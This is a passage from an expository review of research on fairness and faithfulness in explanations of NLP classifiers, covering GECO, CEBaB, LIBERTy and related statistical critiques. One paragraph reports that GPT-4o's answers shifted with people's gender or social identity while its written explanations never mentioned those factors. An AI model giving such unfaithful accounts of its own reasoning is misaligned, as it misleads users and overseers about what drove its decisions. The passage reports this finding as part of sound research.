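An experiment on images points to another possible cause of low scores. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 pictures of dogs, and added a translucent watermark to some of them. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the confounded version, half of each in the balanced version, and none in the third.

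They first checked whether the networks had learned to use the watermark. The table shows the probability that a network correctly ranks a random picture of one animal against a random picture of the other. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
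| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The network trained on confounded pictures did worse when the watermark no longer predicted the label, so it had relied on the watermark. The network trained on balanced pictures did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods on each test picture with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever pictures the network had been trained on. Across all the networks, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had been trained on confounded or balanced pictures explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, also highlighted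 the watermark.

Some of the importance that the explanations assign to the watermark may be faithful, because a network trained on balanced pictures could use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the animal underneath. The watermark evidently also affected the outputs of networks that had never seen one in training, since they did worse on pictures that contained one. The explanations assigned it even more importance for these networks than for the others.

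Another result is harder to explain this way. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. The two gradient methods probably did this because they multiply a gradient by the distance between the input and a baseline. With a baseline of zero, a pixel stored as a number close to zero gets little importance however the network uses it.

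Clark and colleagues conclude that striking features of the test picture drive attributions far more than what the network has learned does. They tested only one type of network, with the methods' default settings, and they didn't control the rest of the picture, so the animals may have received as much importance as the watermark. A similar problem could arise with text, because integrated gradients multiplies by the distance between a word's embedding and the baseline, so a word could get a high score just for having an unusual embedding. The experiment would be easy to repeat with text by planting a word in 80% of one class and 20% of the other, in half of each, or in neither.

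### Finding the cause

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on "kitchen" is to change the word and watch the output. Changing "He cooks in the kitchen" to "He cooks in the garage" leaves a normal sentence, whereas deleting the word would leave a broken one. The classifier's raw score is a better measure than its probability, because the probability can stay near 99.9% even when the score changes. If the score stays the same across several replacements, the classifier probably doesn't rely on the word here, and an explanation that highlights the word is probably wrong. If the score moves towards "male", the explanation may have found a real stereotype.

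Replacing a suppressor would also change the output, so the tester has to change the noise along with it. In the invented classifier that subtracts 1 for "Eleanor", suppose "Edward" adds 1. "He meets Eleanor and thanks her" scores −1. Replacing only the name gives "He meets Edward and thanks her", which scores 1 and gets the wrong label. Replacing the pronoun too gives "He meets Edward and thanks him", which scores −1 again. The effect of a stereotype would not normally disappear when the tester changes another word too.

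Comparing the classifier with one trained only on balanced data also helps to separate the two causes. Balanced training data contains no link between "kitchen" and women, but it can still contain suppressors. If both classifiers respond to "Eleanor", the cause is probably in the task. Pre-training is probably the cause if only the pre-trained classifier responds to "kitchen". The two networks must have the same design, so GECOBench's small model can't be compared with BERT in this way.

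## Are explanations equally good for the male and the female version?

A good average score can hide a difference in explanation quality between men and women. Dhaini and colleagues imagine a system that gives the same wrong diagnosis to a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The woman's explanation exposes the error, so her doctor can correct it. The man's explanation highlights plausible symptoms, so his doctor trusts the diagnosis and the man is harmed.

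Researchers first looked for such differences in tables of personal data. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on records of loan applicants, students and defendants. It found a significant difference between the sexes or races in 30 of 162 tests, where chance alone would produce about eight. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a simple stand-in model, such as the one LIME fits, agrees with the real classifier. For a neural network trained on law students' records, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below average. Making the classifiers fairer reduced most gaps but did not close them. Unlike matched sentences, though, the records of men and women in such tables differ in many ways besides sex, and Balagopalan and colleagues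 could often predict a person's group from the other columns.

### Seven scores for every explanation

Dhaini and colleagues fine-tuned five language models: BERT, the much smaller TinyBERT, GPT-2, FairBERTa and RoBERTa-large, which is the largest at 355 million parameters. They explained the predictions with six methods: gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, integrated gradients times input, LIME and SHAP. They scored each explanation on seven measures that don't require marked words.

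| Score | What it measures | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in confidence after deleting the important words | high |
| Sufficiency | Fall in confidence when only the important words remain | low |
| Soft comprehensiveness | Fall in confidence after blanking each embedding in proportion to its importance | high |
| Soft sufficiency | One minus the fall in confidence after keeping each embedding in proportion to its importance | high |
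| Gini index | How strongly the importance is concentrated on a few words | high |
| Sparsity | Share of words that score at least 0.1 | low |
| Sensitivity | Largest relative change in the explanation after a tiny change to the input | low |

(The main text of the paper calls low soft sufficiency better, but the formula in its appendix implies the opposite.)

They used the male and female versions in both GECO sets, the COMPAS records of 4,997 men and 1,175 women, and their own Stereotypes set of 1,675 sentence pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first pairs for the Stereotypes set were too subtle, so they asked for sentences more like "I was surprised to see a woman doctor articulate herself so well." That makes the classifier's task clearer, but few people write so bluntly. They also don't report how many of the stereotypes concern women. If most do, "female" and the label "yes" largely coincide,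 and a gap between the genders could be due to a gap between the two labels.

They trained every model five times on each dataset. For each run, method and score, they compared the list of male results with the list of female results using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one list tend to be higher. They called a difference significant at p ≤ 0.05 and considerable if Cohen's d was at least 0.2 in either direction:

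d = (mean for male − mean for female) / √[(variance for male + variance for female) / 2]

Of 5,040 tests, 3,647 (72.4%) showed a significant difference and 2,761 (54.8%) a considerable one as well. The counts in their tables add up to slightly less, about 3,500, and break down as follows:

| Data | Models | Tests | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECO, all-words set | five, fine-tuned | 1,050 | 85% |
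| GECO, subject-only set | five, fine-tuned | 1,050 | 81% |
| COMPAS | five, fine-tuned | 1,050 | 55% |
| Stereotypes | five, fine-tuned | 1,050 | 48% |
| Both GECO sets | BERT and GPT-2, trained from scratch | 840 | 83% |

No method escaped. The share of considerable differences ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for integrated gradients times input.

Dhaini and colleagues correctly expected the most differences on GECO, where gender is the label. They also expected fewer on COMPAS than on the Stereotypes set, because gender affects the COMPAS label less, but they found slightly more. COMPAS has nearly twice as many test texts, which makes small differences easier to detect, and the men and women in it have different criminal records.

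They also suggest that larger models may produce fewer differences, since RoBERTa-large had the fewest on COMPAS. That evidence is weak because RoBERTa-large gave every defendant the same answer, which left almost nothing to explain. In every run, it was right for 0% of the defendants with one label and 100% of those with the other.

### What would a paired test do?

If the two versions always had equally good explanations, about 252 of the 5,040 tests would still be significant at the 5% threshold. The observed number is more than fourteen times that. This total overstates the amount of evidence, because the tests reuse the same models and sentences, and several models gave nearly identical results in all five runs on the Stereotypes set. Even so, chance is very unlikely to account for so many significant results.

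A stranger feature of the analysis is that it ignores the pairing. The program of Dhaini and colleagues goes through the sentences pair by pair, but then puts the male and female scores into separate lists and forgets which belong together. These invented comprehensiveness scores show what gets lost:

| Pair | Male version | Female version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
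| 2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The two lists cover almost the same range, so the Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.70. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a paired test and uses only the differences in the last column. If gender had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all six would have the same sign with a probability of 2/2⁶ = 0.03. The paired test detects the effect because it removes the much larger variation between sentences.

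Pairing would therefore probably have produced more significant results on GECO and the Stereotypes set, so this weakness doesn't threaten the main finding. But it makes the 72.4% figure hard to interpret, because that figure depends on how much the sentences vary. A paired analysis would also give the average difference within a pair, which is more useful than another p-value. Here that difference is only 0.035, which may be too small to matter. COMPAS has no pairs, so the unpaired test is the right one there.

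### Did the methods cause the differences?

In their introduction, Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the bias is "mainly influenced by the explanation methods". Later they say, more cautiously, that the methods can contribute to it. Their main evidence is the experiment with BERT and GPT-2 trained from scratch on GECO. These models had been trained on no other text, yet 83% of the tests on them were significant, compared with 84% for the pre-trained versions on the same data.

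This shows that the differences can arise without pre-training. The classifier itself may treat the two labels differently, so the explanation methods may not be the cause. If its outputs for the male and female versions were the same when the same words were removed, LIME and SHAP would give both versions the same scores, apart from random sampling error.

One likely asymmetry is the classifier's default answer. A two-class classifier has to choose a label even for a badly damaged text. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on whole sentences but falls back to 0.80 for "male" when most of the text is blank. The explanations of the two versions are equally good:

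| Version | Correct label, whole text | Correct label, blanked text | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Female | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The female version scores better on soft comprehensiveness and the male version on soft sufficiency, even though the explanations themselves don't differ. Dhaini and colleagues found this pattern in both pre-trained models and models trained from scratch. They had checked the models for bias, and BERT, for example, classified 99.6% of male and 99.1% of female sentences correctly in the all-words set. But accuracy on complete sentences doesn't show how a model handles sentences with some of their information removed.

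Some of the effect sizes also suggest that the model gives the same default answer for every damaged text. For FairBERTa explained with LIME on the all-words set, one of the seven scores has an average d of 20.9, so the male and female averages are about 21 standard deviations apart. Such a uniform difference is hard to attribute to explanation quality, because explanations vary from sentence to sentence, but a default answer could easily produce it.

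Other results support this reading. Dhaini and colleagues observe that a given model's faithfulness scores often favour the same gender whichever method they use, and infer that the model has more influence than the method on which gender is favoured. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness by definition depend on properties of the model. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), a study of medical reports, found that both scores changed with the number of examples in a class, but could not tell whether the explanations were better or the model was just more confident. GECO's classes are the same size, but the study shows that scores can differ between labels for reasons unrelated to explanation quality.

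The choice of explanation method seems to affect how much asymmetry is visible. With the same RoBERTa-large model and the same GECO sentences, the Gini index and sparsity differed significantly between the male and female versions in 39 of 40 tests of LIME and SHAP, but in only 8 of 80 tests of the four gradient-based methods. LIME and SHAP run the model on texts with words removed or masked, so the model's default answer can influence their explanations.

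As a simple control to separate these causes, a tester could give the words random importance and calculate the same scores. If the gap between the male and female versions remains, the quality of the explanations can't be its cause. The sentences about Monday and Tuesday suggested earlier would be a second control. If their two versions differ just as much, the gap comes from having two labels, not from gender.

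### How "he" and "she" can differ in balanced data

GECO is balanced only in its unmarked words. The marked words are not symmetrical, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". In the all-words set, "He forgets his coat" and "He thanks him" would become "She forgets her coat" and "She thanks her", so the four sentences contain "her" twice but "his" and "him" once each. Training only on GECO gives a classifier more examples of "her" than of "him", so it may respond more strongly to "her".

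Embeddings are another possible source of a difference between the two versions. When a model is trained from scratch, "he" and "she" start with different random embeddings, and one may end up longer than the other. An explanation method that multiplies by the input would then tend to give more importance to the word with the longer embedding. This would favour "he" in some runs and "she" in others.

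There are signs of this in the effect sizes. For GPT-2 on the subject-only set, one score differed significantly in all five runs for all six methods. Yet its average d was only 0.29 to 0.62, with a standard deviation of 3.5 to 3.9. Five values can have such a small average and such a large spread only if some are positive and others negative, so some runs strongly favoured male sentences and others female ones. A count of significant runs hides this. (The score is probably soft sufficiency, but the column headings in that appendix don't match the counts in the main table. The argument holds for any of the seven scores.)

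Word position is less likely to cause a difference between the two versions. Attribution methods can give higher scores to certain positions even when the text contains no signal, but "he" and "she" appear in the same position, so this bias affects both versions equally. The exceptions are pairs in which the tokenizer splits one word into more tokens than the other, as it may do with "actress" and "actor".

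Models trained from scratch also show asymmetries in attributions between the male and female versions. At least for this kind of asymmetry, that contradicts Wilming and colleagues' argument that any remaining asymmetry in attributions on GECO can be traced back to pre-training. Even for FairBERTa, whose training text was rewritten, 79% of the tests on GECO were significant, compared with 82% for BERT.

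Pre-training may still affect which scores differ. For BERT and GPT-2 on GECO, sensitivity differed significantly in 112 of 120 tests with pre-training and 66 of 120 without it. Significant gaps in sparsity were more common without pre-training, at 91 compared with 54. These two changes nearly cancel, which is why the overall rates of 84% and 83% are so similar.

### Explanations written by language models

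When a large language model also explains a decision in ordinary sentences, the wording can differ between groups as well as the importance. In a test question about social stereotypes from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), changing the people's genders or social identities had a large effect on GPT-4o's answer, but its explanations never mentioned either as an influence.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) swapped attributes to find out where such differences come from. They trained classifiers without protected attributes on data about loan applicants, employees, school students and law school applicants. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and calculated SHAP values. Five language models then turned each person's three most important features into a short explanation addressed to that person. The SHAP values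 were the reference for checking whether each explanation was accurate.

Each language model wrote explanations under three conditions. The prompt stated the person's protected attributes, left them out, or gave a false value for one of them and kept everything else the same. If a difference between groups remains when the attribute is hidden, the person's other characteristics must be causing it. If a difference appears when only the stated attribute changes, that attribute is the cause.

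| What was measured | Groups as they are | After changing the stated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: correct direction for the top feature, employees | aged 21–30: 34%; 31 and over: 67% | younger employees described as older: 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6: race mentioned, law school applicants | non-white: 38%; white: 12% | non-white applicants described as white: 10% |
| GPT-4.1: tone from −1 to 1, school students | girls: 0.44; boys: 0.37 | girls described as boys: 0.36 |

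The employees' stated age made almost no difference. According to the SHAP values, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Younger employees and women were more likely to have experience in that range, so they received more false explanations.

For the law school applicants and students, the stated attribute was the cause. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned race, it was mostly to assure applicants that race had played no part in the decision. Explanations were limited to 250 words, so this reassurance left less room for other content. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the model was given their race and 28.0% when it wasn't.

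Van den Bulck and colleagues used paired tests wherever they compared two explanations for the same person, and corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. After this correction, 59 differences remained significant: 19 in accuracy, 34 in which features the explanations mentioned and 6 in tone. Only the two most expensive models, used without protected attributes, showed no significant difference between groups. With 100 people per dataset, though, the study could have missed small differences.

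Their design works because gender isn't the label, so they can change a person's stated gender without changing the classifier's decision or its SHAP values. In GECO, gender is the label, so the effect of gender on an explanation can't be separated from the effect of the label.

Testing whether the absolute difference between two explanations is above zero can make almost any pair look unfair. Veldanda (2026) used this test in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, where five language models justified fixed decisions about people whose names suggested different groups, and found significant differences on all eight measures. Suppose the woman's explanation is ten words longer in half the pairs and ten words shorter in the other half. Neither gender gets longer explanations on average, yet the absolute difference is ten words in every pair. A better test would keep the sign of the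 difference, or compare the absolute differences with those between two names from the same group.

No published study appears to have tested a current large language model on GECO. Wilming and colleagues mention GPT models as a possible extension but tested only BERT and their small model, and the largest model Dhaini and colleagues tested was RoBERTa-large. Testers could run the same gradient-based tests on a model with downloadable weights. For a model available only through a website or API, they would have to use methods such as LIME that need only its outputs, or prompt it to name the words that mattered and compare its answer with the marked words.

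## How realistic can the text be before the known answer is lost?

GECO's marks are exact because it uses single short sentences that people checked by hand. Medical notes and job applications run to hundreds of words, and a person's gender, race or age can affect almost any of those words. Researchers have built more realistic datasets, but the more closely a dataset resembles such texts, the less exactly they know what a correct explanation would be.

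| Kind of text | Known answer | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token strings | No token matters | Nothing in the text predicts the label | Any resemblance to language |
| Planted words | The planted tokens | An accurate classifier must use them | A decisive word with a meaning of its own |
| Templates | The words in the blanks | Everything outside the blanks is identical | Variety of sentences |
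| Edited natural sentences | The changed words | Unchanged words carry no information about the label | Long texts, and attributes that a few words can't express |
| Human-written counterfactuals | A change in the model's output | People checked that the intended attribute changed | Marked words, and certainty that nothing else changed |
| Texts generated from a causal model | A change in the model's output, including knock-on effects | The causes of every attribute are known | Human authors and real causes |

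When people or language models rewrite whole texts, too many words change for any short list of them to be the right answer. Researchers instead measure how much the classifier's output changes when one attribute of the text changes, and test explanations against that measurement.

### Sentences with blanks

A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION]." *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) presents the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which is built from eleven templates. Each template has a blank for one of 40 first names or 20 phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son". Seven of the templates also have a blank for one of 20 emotion words. This gives 7 × 60 × 20 + 4 × 60 = 8,640 sentences.

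In "My daughter feels furious", the emotion word determines the emotion expressed, so it would be easy to mark as the correct answer for an explanation. Kiritchenko and Mohammad instead used the sentences to test the predictions of 219 systems entered in a competition for rating the emotions in tweets from 0 to 1. Most systems gave significantly higher scores to sentences about one gender or one race. For anger, 21 of 46 systems rated the sentences about women higher, 13 rated those about men higher, and 12 showed no significant difference. The differences were small, typically about 0.02.

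A classifier trained on such short sentences could simply memorise the emotion words. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) therefore expanded the corpus to 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. The additions were places, relatives, times of day, ambiguous emotion words, and extra sentences that occur more often with certain emotions. Each sentence has one counterpart with the other gender and one with the other race. For example, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" is paired with a sentence about Dan to change the gender and one about Nia to change the race.

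They trained BERT to recognise the emotion on three versions of the data. The person's gender or race was unrelated to the emotion in the balanced version, correlated with it in the gentle version, and more strongly correlated in the aggressive version. They then swapped the person's gender or race and added up the absolute changes in the classifier's output probabilities. If the probabilities of three emotions change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The largest possible value is 2.

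| Swap | Training data | Correlation with emotion | Measured effect | CausaLM's estimate | Comparison of group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Gender | Gentle | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| Gender | Aggressive | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 |
| Race | Gentle | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
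| Race | Aggressive | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 |

The measured effect is the known answer, and the last two columns give estimates of it made without the swapped sentences. CausaLM trains a second copy of BERT to discard information about the attribute, then compares the outputs of classifiers built on the two copies. Its estimates are within 0.04 of the true value, but its estimate for race in balanced data is more than three times the true value. Comparing the average output for men with the average output for women gives much less accurate estimates.

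Gender had an effect of 0.086 even when the training data gave the classifier no reason to use it. Feder and colleagues conclude that BERT already contained information about gender from pre-training. Each swap also changes the name, however, and a classifier may react to any new name. The race swaps are a rough control for this, since they change the name too, and in balanced data they moved the output by only 0.014. The control is imperfect because gender swaps also change the pronouns.

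### Reword the template and the bias moves

A template repeats the same sentence structure many times, along with any peculiarity of that structure. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much this matters by rewording existing templates. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTION] due to the situation." They made 40 variants of seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and used each one to test a RoBERTa-based sentiment classifier for gender bias.

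For 13 of the 40 variants, the verdict differed from the original template's. In nine cases a significant bias towards men disappeared, in three a bias towards men appeared, and in one the bias reversed. Twelve of these changes may be small, because the result only crossed the threshold for significance, which can happen when the underlying difference barely changes.

Their results for masked-word prediction are harder to dismiss, because the numbers themselves move. They measured the share of positive traits that the model associates more strongly with men than with women:

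| Template | Positive traits associated more with men |
|---|---|
| [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]. | 21.7% |
| [TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE]. | 66.5% |
| [TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE]. | 6.1% |

Someone who used only the past-tense template would conclude that the model favours men, but either of the other templates would lead them to the opposite conclusion. Across all four tasks studied, the effect of rewording on the average bias score ranged from an 81% fall to a 162% rise.

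The same problem would affect a template-based test of explanations. If an attribution method scores well on 1,200 sentences of the form "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION]", that is closer to one success than to 1,200. GECO's 1,610 different base sentences are an advantage over eleven templates, even though its total number of sentences is about the same.

### From marked words to measured effects

Restaurant reviews are short, but people write them freely and can express the same opinion in many ways. For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues paid people to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. The goal of each edit was to change one of four attributes (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave everything else as it was. An edit might make the food bad, for example, or remove any opinion of the service. Five people then labelled each attribute as positive, negative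 or unknown, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, and the majority label matched the goal for 99% of the edits.

The classifier predicts the star rating. Write N(x) for its list of probabilities for one to five stars, x for a review, and x′ for a version with one attribute changed. The effect of the change on this review is

effect = N(x′) − N(x)

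Abraham and colleagues call this the individual causal concept effect, where a concept is an attribute such as food quality. In one pair from the dataset, "The food was average, but the service was terrible" becomes "The food was above average, but the service was terrible." People gave the first version two stars and the second three. The probabilities below are invented:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
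|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average food | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Above-average food | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Effect | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| An explanation's prediction | −0.10 | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

The expected rating rises from 1.96 to 2.68 stars. An explanation method has to predict the effect from the first review alone. Here its prediction is off by 0.10 for one star and by 0.10 for two stars, so its error is √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14. Abraham and colleagues also use two other distances, one comparing only the direction of the predicted and actual effects and the other only their size.

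Unlike GECO's marks, this known answer doesn't require balanced data, because the correct effect is by definition whatever the classifier does. If the classifier gives too much weight to bad service, a correct explanation has to show that. Abraham and colleagues deliberately trained on only one version of each review, so that the classifier would learn as it would from ordinary data.

BERT seems to overreact. The table compares the average effect of changing an attribute from negative to positive on people's ratings and on BERT's predicted ratings.

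| Attribute | People's ratings (stars) | BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The ranking of effects is well aligned between BERT and people, as Abraham and colleagues say, but the effect of service is 45% larger for BERT.

Most explanation methods did worse than a simple baseline. To predict how the classifier's output would change if the food in a review were bad, the baseline finds a different review with bad food but otherwise the same attributes, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. Only two of the other methods matched it on any of the three distances. The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, because it is given the change it has to predict and several of the methods are not.

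### How approximate is a human edit?

Nobody can say which words in a CEBaB review an explanation should highlight, because changing the review's description of the food from good to bad may take one word or a new paragraph. Abraham and colleagues measured the share of characters that each edit changed and found peaks at about 28% and 77%, so many of the edits replaced most of the review.

An edit can also change more than it should. Two versions of one review read "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Most labellers marked the ambiance as negative in the first and unknown in the second, so the pair counts as a change in ambiance alone. But the rating rose from one star to five, while removing a complaint about ambiance raises it by 0.91 stars on average. The edit reversed the opinion of the whole visit, so an explanation method that predicts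 a modest effect for ambiance will lose points even though its prediction is reasonable.

Later papers therefore call these texts approximate counterfactuals. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) used 19,684 pairs of them to train explanation methods. *MCCE* (2024) describes CEBaB as the only known dataset of approximate counterfactuals that people had verified. GECO arguably qualifies too, but only because it is limited to single sentences and a few permitted replacements.

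### Passing a change through a causal graph

People who change one attribute of a text usually leave the others unchanged, but in real life one attribute can influence others. A woman and a man who apply for the same job may have different work histories partly because of their gender, so changing "he" to "she" in an application doesn't produce the application a woman would have sent.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by specifying the causes first. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to those it influences, and an equation for each attribute. A program draws random numbers, calculates the attributes, and passes them to the language model GPT-4o with a few personal details and an outline. GPT-4o then writes the text. To change an attribute, the program keeps the same random numbers, personal details and outline, sets the new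 value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o always picks its most probable next token, so chance doesn't add further differences.

The three datasets imitate decisions with serious consequences:

| Dataset | Text | The model predicts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 |
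| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | The disease | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | The quality of the applicant | 998 | 313 |

One published example concerns James, an African American nurse who works in psychiatry. The equation for a nurse's department is

D = round(0.5 × G + 0.4 × R + 0.4 + noise)

with the result kept between 0 and 3. G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and R is a number for race, which is 0 for James. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. Suppose the noise for James is 0.8. As a man he gets 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. As a woman the same nurse gets 1.2, which rounds to 1 and means intensive care. The rewritten interview therefore has a different gender and a different department.

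Both changes affect the risk of violence. Its equation includes the term 0.5 × (G + D), which falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Half of that drop comes directly from gender and half through the department. A GECO-style edit would change "James" and "male" but leave the nurse in psychiatry, so it would show only how the gendered words affect the model's output. Both edits are valid, and someone investigating discrimination may well care about both the effect of the gendered words alone and the full effect of gender, including the part that comes through the department.

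The equations are crude. Race is coded as 0 for African American, 1 for Hispanic, 2 for white and 3 for Asian, and the program multiplies this code by 0.4. Being Asian instead of African American therefore adds 1.2 to the department score, which is not a realistic description of hospitals. Toker and colleagues argue that the graph doesn't need to match the world, because they are testing explanations of a model, and a text's effect on the model's output is real even when the nurse it describes is invented. I think this is right for comparing explanation methods, but the measured effects aren't evidence about real nurses.

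Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts and rated the language highly. They found that the texts stated or implied 94.2% of the attribute values, but only 84.7% in the CV dataset. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o leaves sensitive attributes out of the CV texts. If a statement never reveals the applicant's race, a model's prediction cannot reflect a change in race.

### Getting the order right

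Many explanation methods produce scores on an arbitrary scale, so they can't predict the size of an effect. Toker and colleagues propose a measure called order-faithfulness, which asks only whether an explanation ranks two changes to the same text correctly. For each class, it checks which change raises the probability more and whether the explanation agrees. The numbers in this example are invented:

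| Class | Effect of changing gender | Effect of changing age | Explanation's score for gender | Explanation's score for age | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violence | +0.25 | +0.10 | 5 | 3 | yes |
| Verbal | +0.05 | 0.00 | −1 | 2 | no |
| Physical | −0.30 | −0.10 | −6 | −2 | yes |

The order-faithfulness is 2/3. An explanation that picked the order at random would score about 0.5.

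Toker and colleagues used this measure and the error distance from CEBaB to compare methods on five models. They trained three of the models (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model) on the generated texts, and used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without this training. The averages are below, with the best method first.

| Method | Error (low is good) | Order-faithfulness | For DeBERTa | For GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
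| Match texts using a trained classifier | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Match on predicted attributes (better of two versions) | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Match on general similarity (better of two versions) | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Erase the attribute inside the model (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | not tested |

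Like the simple baseline in CEBaB, matching searches a collection for similar texts that already have the new attribute value, then compares the model's outputs on those texts and the original. The best version measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label, which probably explains much of its 0.88 score when the explained model is also a DeBERTa. Its lead nearly disappears when the explained model is GPT-4o.

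Rewriting by a language model did about as well as guessing the order, although an earlier study found it the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB rewards imitating human editors, which language models do well. A weakness in LIBERTy may also explain the poor result. A language model can't know that, in this invented world, making a nurse female may move her from psychiatry to intensive care. The matching methods can pick up such rules because they draw on texts from that world.

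The comparison also puts rewriting at a slight disadvantage. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV dataset and say they chose the best one for the main experiment. But in their results, the chosen prompt had an order-faithfulness of 0.54, while a simpler prompt that told the model to keep all other attributes fixed had 0.58.

### Do large models ignore race and gender?

The same pairs show how strongly each model reacts to an attribute. The table gives the sum of the absolute changes in class probabilities. The last row gives the effect that the equations themselves produce.

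| Model | Nurses: gender | Nurses: race | Nurses: age | CVs: gender | CVs: race | CVs: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | 1.314 | 0.691 | 1.045 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.227 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.283 | 0.374 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.594 | 0.724 | 0.300 | 0.208 | 0.417 | 0.355 |
| Equations | 1.271 | 0.484 | 1.154 | 0.369 | 0.636 | 0.913 |

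The predictions of Llama and GPT-4o mostly change less than the equations would justify. Toker and colleagues believe this is because developers trained the two models to disregard demographic attributes. That may be part of the explanation, but race affects GPT-4o's predictions in the nurse interviews more than it affects those of the trained Qwen model. Llama and GPT-4o were also not trained on the invented rules, so we would expect weaker effects for every attribute. In the disease dataset, general weakness affects GPT-4o's predictions about half as much as DeBERTa's (0.215 against 0.415), and no developer would train a model to ignore a symptom. Llama and GPT-4o are both 2024 models, so the figures may not describe current ones.

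### Why race, age and dialect are harder to mark

In English, a few short words carry much of the information about gender, so GECO can mark them. Other attributes have no equivalent of "he" and "she". In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, first names are the only sign of race, such as "Latoya" and "Darnell" against "Amanda" and "Adam". A name is easy to mark, but it can also suggest a person's age or social class. If a classifier reacts to "Latoya", the tester knows that the name caused the reaction but can't tell whether the classifier was responding to race.

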